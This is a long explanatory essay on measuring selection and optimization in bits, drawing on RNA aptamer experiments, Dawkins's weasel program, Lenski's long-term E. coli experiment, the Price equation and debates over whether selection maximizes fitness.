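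Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, illustrate functional information with ten-letter messages that would bring the fire brigade to Main Street. FIREONMAIN and MAINSTFIRE would work, as would some misspelt versions. Hazen and colleagues guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible messages would work, which comes to about 37 bits (they give 36).

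As with any score in bits, the result depends on the ordering, so an RNA molecule may have many bits for speeding up one reaction and none for others. If no configuration can perform a function, the measure is undefined. Hazen and colleagues would also apply it to sand ripples, with the energy that the ripples dissipate as the function, so the formula doesn't separate living things from everything else.

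They also tested random programs in Avida, a virtual world of self-copying computer programs. About one in a thousand random programs with around a hundred instructions could do some logic or arithmetic, so this ability takes about 10 bits. In a larger test, they generated ten million programs of 300 instructions and counted how often each carried out one logical operation. The few that did so more than 73 times were isolated cases, and repeating the experiment turned up different ones. We should expect this from the log₂ N limit, because ten million samples give about 23 bits, and results near that level depend on a few lucky draws.

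### Searching random RNA

RNA suits these measurements because a strand carries a sequence that enzymes can copy and folds into a shape that may have a function. Biochemists can search pools of more than 10^15 different sequences for aptamers, which are strands that bind a particular molecule (Wilson and Szostak, 1999, *In Vitro Selection of Functional Nucleic Acids*).

*In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity* (Carothers and Szostak, 2006) describes the procedure. Chemists make random DNA, copy it into RNA and pour the RNA through a column that holds a target molecule. Most strands wash through. The chemists release the ones that stuck, copy them back into DNA, multiply them and repeat the cycle until strands that bind the target dominate.

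Even 10^15 strands are a tiny share of the possibilities. A strand of 74 bases, the length of a small transfer RNA, has more than 10^44 possible sequences. These searches succeed only because many different sequences can do the same job.

In 1993 Sassanfar and Szostak used the method to find RNA that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that roughly one strand in 10^10 to 10^11 binds a given small molecule well, which corresponds to 33 to 37 bits. A pool of 10^15 strands should therefore contain at least 10,000 that do. Other laboratories later found the same ATP-binding motif several times. Carothers and Szostak explain that selection tends to find the simplest motif that passes the test, because simple motifs are the most common. When chemists also required the RNA to distinguish ATP from the similar molecule AMP, they found a different, more complex motif.

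Some functions are much easier to find. Knight and Yarus (2003), in *Finding specific RNA motifs*, calculate that a few zeptomoles of random RNA almost certainly include strands that bind the amino acid isoleucine. A zeptomole is 602 molecules, so this function may take closer to 10 bits than 35. They point out that a motif made of several short pieces is more common than an unbroken one with the same number of required bases, because the pieces can lie at many different distances apart.

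In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) measured how much more information RNA needs to bind its target more tightly. They compared eleven kinds of RNA that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP, all from a pool of 5 × 10^14 sequences. Half the pool was entirely random. The other half had a ready-made hairpin (a short double-stranded stem closed by a loop) in the middle, with 26 random bases on each side. The weakest binder needed a GTP concentration of 8 micromolar for half its strands to hold a GTP molecule, and the strongest needed 9 nanomolar, a nearly 900-fold difference in binding strength.

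For each kind, they ran further selections to find which variants still worked. A position where only one of the four bases works takes 2 bits to specify, and a position where any base works takes none. They found that binding ten times more tightly required about 10 more bits, the equivalent of five more fixed positions, so the tighter binder was about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences.

This makes larger pools a very inefficient way to get better binders. If the trend continued, improving on the 9-nanomolar binder by another factor of 1,000 would take about 30 more bits, which means a pool a billion times larger, or something like 20 kg of RNA.

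Designing part of the molecule in advance reduces the selection needed to find a good binder. Seven of the eleven kinds came from the half of the pool with the hairpin, including six of the seven that bound more tightly than 300 nanomolar. Carothers and Szostak estimate that the hairpin made good binders 250 to 1,000 times more likely. The pool's designers had therefore supplied 8 to 10 bits before the selection began.

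Several of the eleven were so complex that the pool was very unlikely to contain them. Carothers and Szostak suggest that a huge number of different complex solutions exist, so a few turn up even though each is very improbable. If they are right, the log₂ N limit still holds, because it concerns the chance of finding any RNA that binds this well, whereas the 2004 measurements give the rarity of one particular structure.

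*Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP* (Carothers, Davis and colleagues, 2006) compares a GTP aptamer that takes about 45 bits to specify with a weaker aptamer that takes about 35, to find out what the extra information does. Both bind their targets in a similar way and are about equally selective. Most of the difference in binding strength seems to come from contacts within the RNA that hold it in shape. Eleven aptamers are a small sample for a general rule, although a pair of RNA catalysts fits the same pattern.

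### Enriching a pool and changing it

These experiments run for several rounds, but repetition alone doesn't make selection cumulative. Chemists need more than one round because some useless strands also stick to the column.

Suppose one strand in 10^11 binds, and each round makes binders 1,000 times more common relative to the rest. After three rounds they make up about 1% of the pool, and after four they make up most of it. But perfect copying creates no new sequences, so if the copying is perfect, the result can never be better than the best of the original 10^15 strands, however many rounds follow.

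If the copying introduces errors, each round also tests sequences that were not in the original pool. These differ only slightly from strands that have already done well, so they are much more likely to be good than new random ones. In 1993, David Bartel and Szostak searched for RNA that could join two strands together. They started with about 10^15 sequences, each with 220 random bases, and added copying errors in later rounds to test variants of the strands that had survived the early ones.

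Researchers developed one of those selected RNAs further over the next eight years. They mutated it, selected again and redesigned parts of it to make a catalyst that could act repeatedly. After more engineering, it could copy a template to lengthen a strand by up to six bases. They then attached a new random stretch, selected once more and got a version that could add 14. People did some of the designing, but each stage built on the product of the one before.

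Chemists also mutate known aptamers and select again, which can make them bind several times more tightly, according to *Improving aptamer affinity and determining sequence activity relationships via motif SELEX* (2025). By the 2004 rule, getting even a fivefold improvement without mutation would take a random pool about 125 times larger.

In *Emergence of ATP- and GTP-Binding Aptamers from Single RNA Sequences*, Wachowius, Porebski and colleagues (2023) ran five selections for ATP binding with no initial variety. Each began with a single useless sequence whose middle section was the same base repeated 39 times. A pool of one sequence provides log₂ 1, or zero, bits, so any sequence selected for binding ATP had to come from copying errors. They made these errors frequent and introduced more before every round.

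Two of the five selections produced RNA that bound well. One yielded an ATP binder after eight rounds, along with more than 100 sequences that matched the motif Sassanfar and Szostak had found. Another yielded a strand after 16 rounds that bound GTP even more tightly. This strand showed no measurable binding to ATP in a precise test, although the column had held only ATP. It had probably stuck to the column through an attraction too weak for that test to detect. The pools never became as varied as random ones, even after 24 rounds.

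Wachowius and colleagues didn't trace how gradually the binding improved. Their ATP binder contained six bases that copying had duplicated from the end of the strand, and it did not bind without them. At least one of the changes was therefore larger than a single-base swap.

### Dawkins's phrase program

The best-known illustration of cumulative selection is a small computer program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in "The Blind Watchmaker" (1986). Its target is a line from Hamlet, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each of the line's 28 characters could be any of 26 letters or a space, which makes 27^28, or about 10^40, possible phrases. Hitting the target therefore takes 133 bits, and a computer typing phrases at random would need about 10^40 attempts.

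Dawkins's program starts with a random phrase and makes many copies of it, with a small chance of an error in each character. It compares the copies with the target phrase, keeps the closest one and repeats the process with that copy. The first run produced MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL after 20 generations and reached the target after 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations.

Dawkins didn't say how many copies the program made in each generation. If it made 1,000, the longest run tested 64,000 phrases. The best of 64,000 random phrases would be worth only about 16 bits and would typically have about seven of the 28 characters right.

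The log₂ N limit still holds within each generation. Choosing the best of 1,000 copies is worth at most about 10 bits. But the next generation starts from the winner, so the bits add up. R rounds with N copies each can supply up to

R × log₂ N

bits, whereas the same number of independent samples supplies only log₂(R × N). For 64 rounds of 1,000 copies, this means up to about 640 bits instead of 16. It also means that no program of this kind could reliably reach the phrase in fewer than 14 generations. Dawkins's program took longer because helpful errors are rare and most generations gain much less than 10 bits, as do living populations, where luck also affects which organisms reproduce.

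A combination lock shows why the saving is so large. Suppose the lock has 28 dials with 27 positions each. If it gives no sign until every dial is right, you may have to try all of the roughly 10^40 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, you need to try at most 28 × 27 = 756 positions.

### Selection without a fixed target

Dawkins warned that his program is misleading in important ways, because it judges each phrase by its resemblance to a distant goal. Evolution has no such goal, and selection always depends on whether an organism survives and reproduces now. A sceptic could add that the 133 bits were in the computer from the start, because Dawkins had typed in the target phrase.

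Cumulative selection works without a distant goal if each copy can be scored now and inherits most of what made its parent score well. A column of ATP provides such a score without containing an RNA sequence for the strands to match. Wachowius and colleagues didn't know in advance which sequences would be selected, and they weren't even looking for a GTP binder.

We can't learn from the program how easy evolution is, however. It rewards each correct character regardless of the others, so there is always a small change that would improve the phrase. Only experiments can show whether the same is true of RNA or organisms.

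### When gains fail to accumulate

The phrase program fails if we change its scoring so that a complete phrase scores one and any other phrase scores zero. Nearly all the copies then tie at zero, so the program keeps one at random and again needs something like 10^40 trials.

Some critics of Darwin have argued that living things pose problems of this kind. Dawkins discusses a writer who used the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and whose chick throws out the host's young. The writer claimed that each habit is useless without the others, so all of them must have appeared at once. Dawkins replied that a rudimentary version of the cuckoo's habits, or of an eye, is better than none. This is a claim about each particular organ or habit, and the phrase program provides no evidence for it.

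RNA selected for one task is sometimes a useful starting point for another. Huang and Szostak (2003), in *Evolution of aptamers with a new specificity and new secondary structures*, started from an ATP aptamer and selected for GTP binding instead. After five rounds, three new kinds of aptamer dominated the pool, each with a different fold from the original. Carothers and Szostak cite an aptamer for the amino acid citrulline that needed only three mutations to switch to another amino acid, arginine.

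But they also describe a search for RNA that uses ATP in a chemical reaction. A pool built around an ATP aptamer did no better than a completely random one, even though binding ATP seemed like half of the task.

A search can also get stuck on a mediocre design. In the Avida tests, some levels of performance were missing every time, such as the step from 48 to 49 repetitions of the logical operation. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs belonged to several unrelated designs, each with its own performance limit. If so, small improvements could take a program to that limit, but going further would require a different design.

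A high error rate can also make the program fail. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, about 24% of the copies of a 28-character phrase are perfect, so the best copy is almost never worse than its parent. At 10%, about 5% are perfect, which is still enough if there are 100 copies. But for a 100-character phrase at 10%, only about one copy in 38,000 is perfect, so once the phrase is nearly complete, the best of 100 copies will usually be worse than its parent. RationalWiki's *Dawkins weasel* reports this effect in versions of the program with longer sentences and error rates as high as 10%.

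If copying replaced every character at random, each copy would be a new random guess that kept nothing from its parent. If copying made no errors, the starting phrase would never change. Cumulative selection works only between these extremes, and longer sequences need more accurate copying.

### The first replicator

Cumulative selection needs something that copies itself, so it can't explain how the first one arose. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, a critical essay, quotes Dawkins admitting that cumulative selection must have started with a single-step chance event. The limit on one round of selection therefore matters for the origin of life, even if it doesn't restrict what evolution did afterwards.

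Yudkowsky discussed this event in "The First World Takeover", published a few weeks after his remark about stars. He wrote that the universe had "no search but blind search" for its first nine billion years. A star that burned longer or brighter didn't pass on its characteristics to other stars. The abundance of any kind of object depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted.

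He acknowledged that the draws weren't completely independent, since stars made planets more likely and planets made tidal pools more likely. But a replicator leads to more replicators, some slightly different from it, and the better ones repeat the process, whereas a long-lived star that leads to a planet doesn't lead to slightly different versions of itself.

To illustrate the difference, Yudkowsky supposes that the first replicator had one chance in 10^30 of forming, or about 100 bits. It could still have formed by accident, because every suitable molecule counts as a sample. If there were 10^15 pools, each as large as the biggest that chemists search, they would contain about one success on average. But nobody knows the real odds, and Yudkowsky also mentions that life may have begun with a set of chemicals that helped one another form.

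If the first replicator then made 10^10 copies of itself, the chance of coming across its pattern rose from one in 10^30 to one in 10^20, a gain of about 33 bits from copying alone. Yudkowsky counts this as a kind of optimization, but he thinks copying errors were vastly more important. They produced variants close to something that already worked, some of which were better at copying themselves. The descendants of these better copiers could then reach sequences that the first replicator would hardly ever have produced in one step.

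He argues that the amount of material mattered much less, since a single mountain on the early Earth would have outweighed all the replicators. Replacing the first few tons of replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have left far less living matter, but it would have moved life ahead by billions of years, and the cells would have made up the lost mass after a few easy doublings.

The number of copies matters somewhat, because it determines how many variants each round can test, but extra copies add little. With 10^10 copies in each round, making ten times as many would add at most 3.3 bits to a round, whereas one more round could add up to 33.

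## Natural selection in living populations: twelve lines of bacteria

The best record of cumulative selection in a living population comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began on 24 February 1988 with 12 flasks of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He planned to run it for 2,000 generations, but it passed 80,000 in 2024. *The Forever Experiment*, written by an early colleague, describes it as a project without an end. The pandemic stopped it for six months in 2020, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. It moved to Texas in 2022 and in September 2025 returned to Michigan, where Jeffrey Barrick now runs it.

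### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that he kept the procedure as simple as he could. Each flask holds 10 millilitres of a solution containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, at about 500 million cells. Every day a researcher moves 1% of them into a fresh flask, where they multiply a hundredfold again. That takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 6.6 generations a day.

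Lenski grew each line from a single cell, so the lines began with almost no variety, like the RNA pools that Wachowius and colleagues started from one sequence. The cells also can't swap genes, so any improvement in a line has to come from new mutations in that line.

The laboratory now freezes a sample of each line every 500 generations. *E. coli* survives freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. They mix the two in a flask and count the colonies of each before and after. A harmless genetic marker gives the two kinds of colony different colours. The fitness of the evolved bacteria is their growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so a fitness of 1.7 means that they double 17 times while the ancestor doubles ten times. The descendants could lose these competitions, so calling them fitter means more than that they survived.

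### A curve that keeps rising

Early in the experiment, fitness rose in steps as one mutation after another took over the population in a flask. One line gained about 30% in its first 2,000 generations, in three steps of about 10% each. Fitness then rose more slowly. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that a typical line was about 70% fitter than the ancestor by 50,000 generations.

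Two simple curves fit the first 50,000 generations fairly well. Here w is the average fitness and t is the number of generations:

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

The hyperbola can never rise above about 1.70, whereas the power law has no upper limit.

| Generation | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
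| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 80,000 | 1.77 | 1.66 |

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 new competitions to see which curve better predicted the next 10,000 generations. They used nine of the lines, because the other three had changed in ways that made the standard test unusable. All nine had kept improving. Their fitness rose by an average of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%, so both were too low, but the power law was much closer. The power law has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that it would give a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations.

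The slowdown has at least two causes. A beneficial mutation tends to help a fit cell less than an unfit one. And because these bacteria don't exchange genes, two beneficial mutations that arise in different cells compete, and one is usually lost.

If fitness has no limit, the bacteria have no final state to serve as the target in Flint's definition. We could choose a target such as "fitness above 1.5", which the power law predicts they will reach after about 14,000 generations, but nothing special happens at that point.

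The lines have ended up much alike. A typical pair differs in fitness by only a few percent. In lines with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the protein-coding genes, roughly 25 times what we would expect if they were spread randomly across those genes. Different lines rarely had exactly the same mutation, which suggests that selection favoured changes to these genes, not that the genes mutate unusually often.

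The ranking of the lines can depend on how fitness is measured. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the competitions using fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. Both measures showed the same clear long-term improvement, but they ranked the lines differently at almost every point in time and identified different lines as the fittest overall.

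### The line that began to eat citrate

The solution in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. Citrate could be food, but *E. coli* normally can't grow on it when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this to identify the species. By about 31,500 generations, some cells in one of the 12 lines were growing on citrate, though poorly. By 33,000 generations, better citrate users had evolved and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other lines had acquired the ability after 75,000 generations.

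The long wait had two possible explanations. The trait might need an extraordinarily rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Or it might need a more ordinary mutation that produces the trait only in cells that already carry certain other mutations. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by thawing frozen cells from different points in the line's history and letting them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, cells from every point should be equally likely to evolve the trait.

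Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells descended from the ancestor, or among 9 × 10¹² descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. The researchers concluded that at least one enabling mutation had occurred by generation 20,000. This change hadn't simply raised the mutation rate across the whole genome.

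Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation in an Experimental E. coli Population*, then looked for the mutations. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is inactive when oxygen is present. In this line, a stretch of DNA had been copied next to itself, which put one copy of the gene beside a promoter, a kind of genetic switch, that works in oxygen. ProSocial World (2012) describes three stages: at least two mutations prepared the cells, this duplication let them use a little citrate, and later mutations made them better at it.

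The preparatory mutations spread for reasons other than their future use in eating citrate. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the trait to an earlier adaptation to acetate, a waste product that other cells in the flask released. Gaining access to citrate would have harmed a cell before that adaptation but helped slightly after it. While mutations with large benefits were still common, cells carrying them would have driven out a weak citrate user. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the line had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until this competition subsided.

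The citrate case is therefore direct evidence that later gains can depend on earlier ones. Only its last stage, from weak to strong citrate use, resembles the phrase program's steady climb towards its target. Blount and colleagues suggested that chance events in a population's history matter most for innovations that gradual selection can't easily reach.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question how much the trait depended on history. They cite their group's experiments, in which direct selection for growth on citrate produced citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. This is good evidence that the 31,500-generation wait was partly due to Lenski's conditions, where glucose arrives every day and a weak ability to use citrate brings little benefit. But it doesn't explain why old and young samples differed in the replays,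 because those cells faced the same conditions.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the American population geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population with any number of types. In words and symbols, it is

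change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × d)

Here z is any trait we can measure. The relative fitness w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The quantity d is the average difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual. The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring.

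Suppose that 20 cells out of 100 carry a mutation. We give carriers z = 1 and the rest z = 0, so the average of z is 0.2. Each carrier leaves three offspring and each of the others leaves two, which makes 220 in total, or 2.2 per cell. The relative fitness of a carrier is 3/2.2, or about 1.364. The covariance is then

0.2 × 1.364 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.073

With perfect inheritance, d is zero and the share of carriers rises from 20% to 27.3%. This matches a direct count, since 60 of the 220 offspring are carriers.

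If a tenth of the carriers' offspring lose the mutation, d is −0.1 for carriers. The second term is then 0.2 × 1.364 × (−0.1), or −0.027, and the share rises only to 24.5%. If offspring didn't resemble their parents at all, and 20% of every cell's offspring carried the mutation, d would be −0.8 for carriers and 0.2 for the others. The second term would then be −0.073 and cancel the first, so the mutation's share would stay at 20% even though carriers still left more offspring.

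### What large cumulative pressure requires

Yudkowsky uses the equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) to argue that competition for limited resources is not enough to produce evolution. He lists seven conditions that together produce enough cumulative pressure for complex adaptations. Lenski's bacteria meet all seven, some more fully than others.

| Condition | In the flasks |
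|---|---|
| Things make copies of themselves | Each cell divides in two |
| Their traits vary substantially | Hardly at all at first, but each line has since tested billions of mutations |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | Early winners grew about 10% faster; later advantages are smaller |
| The link between trait and reproduction lasts | Mostly, since the food and temperature stay the same |
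| Offspring inherit traits accurately over many generations | Copying makes roughly one error per 10¹⁰ bases |
| New individuals often make up much of the population | The bacteria multiply a hundredfold every day |
| All this continues for many rounds | More than 80,000 generations so far |

Accurate inheritance matters because useful changes spread slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene come to depend on it. If great-great-grandchildren no longer resembled their ancestors, selection pressure could accumulate over only about four generations. The first enabling mutation for citrate use had to last for more than 11,000 generations before it helped the bacteria use citrate.

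The size of the variation matters too, because a covariance shrinks as the differences shrink. Yudkowsky imagines tiny self-copying machines whose instructions are encrypted, so that changing a single bit scrambles all the instructions. The machines could compete for materials and multiply without evolving much, because nearly every one would be either an exact copy or broken. A commenter correctly objected that a single round of selection can still have dramatic results. If a machine lost the part that stops it from copying itself, its descendants could multiply out of control. This doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's claim, which is about building complex adaptations.

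### How fast selection can gain information

*What is Adaptable Life?* (Jones, 2026) describes natural selection as a process by which information about the environment accumulates in a population. The simplest estimate of its speed uses the most information that one round of selection can add. If half of the offspring in each generation survive to reproduce, selection halves the possibilities, which adds at most 1 bit. In Lenski's experiment, one bacterial cell in 100 is kept each day, which adds at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The bacteria also go through 6.6 generations a day, so the limit is again 1 bit per generation, or 80,000 bits for the experiment so far.

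The bacteria have gained far less than this, because the daily transfer picks cells at random and a fitter cell has an advantage only through having more descendants to pick from. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed counting log₂(1/p) bits whenever selection spreads a gene variant from an initial frequency p to the entire population. He estimated that animals and plants had gained about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits over the past 500 million years.

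By Kimura's rule, a mutation that begins in one cell out of 500 million and takes over the flask contributes about 29 bits. Lenski cites an early estimate of about 3.7 such takeovers per line in the first 2,000 generations, which comes to a little over 100 bits, or about 0.05 bits per generation. Later sequencing found about 7.5 mutations per line over the same period, so the true figure could be up to twice as high. Yudkowsky writes that evolution supplies "thousands of bits of cumulative selection pressure", which would take tens of thousands of generations at these rates, far fewer than natural lineages have had.

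Others have tried to turn the simple limit into a general law. Robert Worden argued in 1995 that a species can gain at most a few bits per generation in total, and usually only a fraction of a bit for any one part of the body. He concluded that the genetic design of the human brain differs from a chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in "Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound" (2007). He reasoned that if selection can remove only about one harmful mutation per generation, and copying makes one error per 10⁸ bases, then selection can protect only about 10⁸ bases. At 2 bits each, this would limit the meaningful information in the human genome to 25 megabytes. According to a later summary of the post, computer simulations failed to support the mathematics, but some limit of this kind is still likely.

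A 2003 analysis by the physicist David MacKay gives a likely reason. In his model, each position in a genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. Suppose there are a million positions, half of them right at first. Individuals then typically differ from the average fitness by about 500 positions, and keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 400. If the survivors reproduce by cloning, a few families soon take over and progress falls to around one position per generation. If they mate, they reshuffle their genes and restore much of the variation, so the population can keep gaining about 300 positions per generation.

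After 100 generations of this, about 53% of the positions would be right. That is a gain of about 2,600 bits per genome over a population of random genomes, although the simple limit is only 100 bits. The limit still holds for a single line of descent, but a sexual organism has many ancestors in each generation, and selection has acted on all of them.

The most general treatment so far is a 2022 paper by Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik, *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far the probabilities of a population's possible gene frequencies differ from what mutation and chance alone would produce. This baseline is very close to the one that a commenter on *mathematical measures of optimization power* proposed, in which chance decides which mutations a population keeps. They prove that information can't grow faster than the population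 size multiplied by the "cost of selection", which is measured by how much fitness varies or how far average fitness falls short of the best. This limit applies to any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination, so one bit per generation is not a universal rule.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik also found that the amount of selection needed to maintain information depends on how a population stores it. Spreading a bit of information across many genes, each only slightly biased towards the better form, takes much less selection than holding one gene firmly in one of two forms. This also weakens the argument for a 25-megabyte limit, which assumes that selection has to protect every base separately.

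### Whether selection maximizes fitness

Mean fitness rose in all nine of the lines that Lenski and colleagues tested. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher seemed to prove that selection always has this effect, with his fundamental theorem of natural selection. A simple version follows from the Price equation when the trait is the number of offspring. If offspring inherit this trait perfectly, its average rises by its variance divided by its mean, and the average can't fall because a variance can't be negative. In the example with 20 carriers, the variance is 0.16 and the mean is 2.2, so the average number of offspring rises by 0.073.

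But this is only the part of the change that selection causes directly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a population's fitness will rise, because mutation or a worsening environment can lower it by more than selection raises it. With frequent mutation, selection may not favour the fittest type. Harris describes a model in which a very fit type loses to a less fit one because nearly every mutation ruins its offspring, while the less fit type's offspring can mutate without much harm. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

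Reshuffling genes can also lower mean fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran proved that when fitness depends on two genes together, mean fitness can fall even if the fitness of every type stays constant. In a simple case, organisms with the combinations AB and ab do equally well, and those with Ab or aB leave half as many offspring. A population that is half AB and half ab has the highest possible mean fitness. If its members mate at random and reshuffle their genes freely, a quarter of the next generation have Ab or aB, and mean fitness drops by 12.5%. By contrast, the mechanical energy of the ball in the valley can only fall.

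There may not be a consistent ranking for a population to climb. Lenski describes an experiment with yeast in which a new type displaced the original and a third type displaced the second, but the original could beat the third. Fitness declined even though selection drove every replacement. Yudkowsky would say that such a population isn't optimizing, as with his cycle of three gene variants. Researchers looked for cycles like this among 21 samples from one of Lenski's lines and found a consistent ranking. But *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports that the benefits of five mutations from the experiment's early generations, which biologists had thought were beneficial in all circumstances, depend on how common each mutation is. According to Lenski, such effects are usually small compared with the overall gain in fitness.

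Chance also determines many outcomes, an effect biologists call drift. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, because the first few carriers can easily die out by chance. In small populations, drift can make a slightly harmful mutation universal.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to defend maximization by applying it to individual organisms instead of the population average. His Formal Darwinism project connects the Price equation with the mathematics of choosing the best strategy. One result is that if every organism is already doing as well as its available strategies allow, selection will change nothing and no available variant could spread. This would justify biologists who explain an animal's behaviour as if the animal were trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

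The philosopher Jonathan Birch replied in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's results establish a maximization principle that matters in biology. Even if optimal behaviour is linked to a population at equilibrium, real populations may not reach that equilibrium. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under particular conditions and then checking whether those conditions held when a trait evolved.

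In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), another philosopher, Samir Okasha, distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with goals from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best designs. He thinks the first can be reasonable if the organism's traits all contribute to the same overall purpose. He is much more doubtful about the second, partly because selection needn't increase fitness.

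Birch's advice fits Lenski's experiment well. The populations are large, the environment hardly changes, and the bacteria don't reshuffle their genes. Under these conditions we should expect fitness to rise, and measured fitness has risen. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require the best possible outcome, so natural selection can still count as an optimization process even though no general maximization law holds.

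### Organisms near physical limits

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for assuming that every feature of an organism is an adaptation. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles between the arches that support the dome. The spandrels are there because the dome needed them, not to hold the mosaics that fit them so well. They argued that many features of organisms may likewise be side effects of how bodies develop.

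Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, treats this as a warning, not a refutation. He asks anyone who thinks an organism maximizes something to measure that quantity, calculate its physical limit and compare the two. He adds that the spandrels are a good solution to the problem of holding up a dome, which is harder than displaying art.

His classic example is the insect eye, which has many small lenses. Smaller lenses divide the view more finely, but they also blur it more, because light spreads out as it passes through a small opening. The sharpest vision comes from a lens width of about

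√(λR)

where λ is the wavelength of light and R is the radius of the head. For a radius of 3 mm and a wavelength of 0.4 micrometres, this is about 35 micrometres. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow measured insects in a Cambridge museum and found that lens width does rise with the square root of head size. The formula has no adjustable numbers, and nobody fitted it to the insects. It should work best for large, slow insects in bright light, since dim light favours bigger lenses.

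Bialek's more recent example is a neuron in the fly's brain that responds to motion. From a single brief response, an observer can tell a movement of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75% of the time, although the spacing between the fly's light receptors is about ten times that difference. Random variation in the arrival of light limits how well any detector can do. For the first 30 milliseconds or so, the neuron performs within a factor of two of this limit.

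Nervous systems vary a great deal from one animal to another. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) shows that such variation is compatible with performance this close to a limit, so selection need not have fixed every detail precisely. The paper examines five systems, including light receptors, a crab's neural circuit and gene activity in fly embryos. In each, some combinations of parameters could change a lot with very little effect on performance.

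One calculation compared 1,141 light receptors in a regular grid with the same number scattered at random. The grid always gathered more information, but over a wide range of conditions the random arrangements were only a few percent worse. This helps explain how human eyes can work so well with irregularly placed receptors. Irregular spacing would do more harm in an insect's eye, because it would make many of the lenses the wrong size.

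Nearly every random arrangement of receptors comes within a few percent of the best one, so arranging them that well counts as almost no bits of optimization. The ability to form a lens or a light receptor at all may require many bits, but we can't infer how many from closeness to a physical limit.

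## Sorting without copying: generations of stars, and minerals

Sorting can happen without reproduction, because some things last longer than others. Yudkowsky uses stars as an example in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be there when you look up, so the stars you see are partly selected for lasting. But if an accident makes one star burn longer than another, nothing copies that feature to later stars. He concludes that astrophysicists shouldn't expect stars to contain complicated parts that seem designed to keep them burning. Such parts would take far more cumulative selection than a single round provides.

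The sorting of stars is also very weak. Only about a tenth of newborn stars are heavier than the Sun, and nearly all the lighter ones that ever formed are still burning. If a tenth of all stars have died, the sorting amounts to log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Most of the stars we can see without a telescope are brighter than the Sun and will burn out sooner. We see them because bright stars are visible from further away, so they aren't a sample of the longest-lived stars.

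### What stars leave to later stars

A commenter on the post objected that stars do affect their successors. The earliest stars contained almost no heavy elements, while later ones contain heavy elements that earlier stars made, and this might change how long they live. Someone replied, incorrectly, that a star's lifetime depends only on its size.

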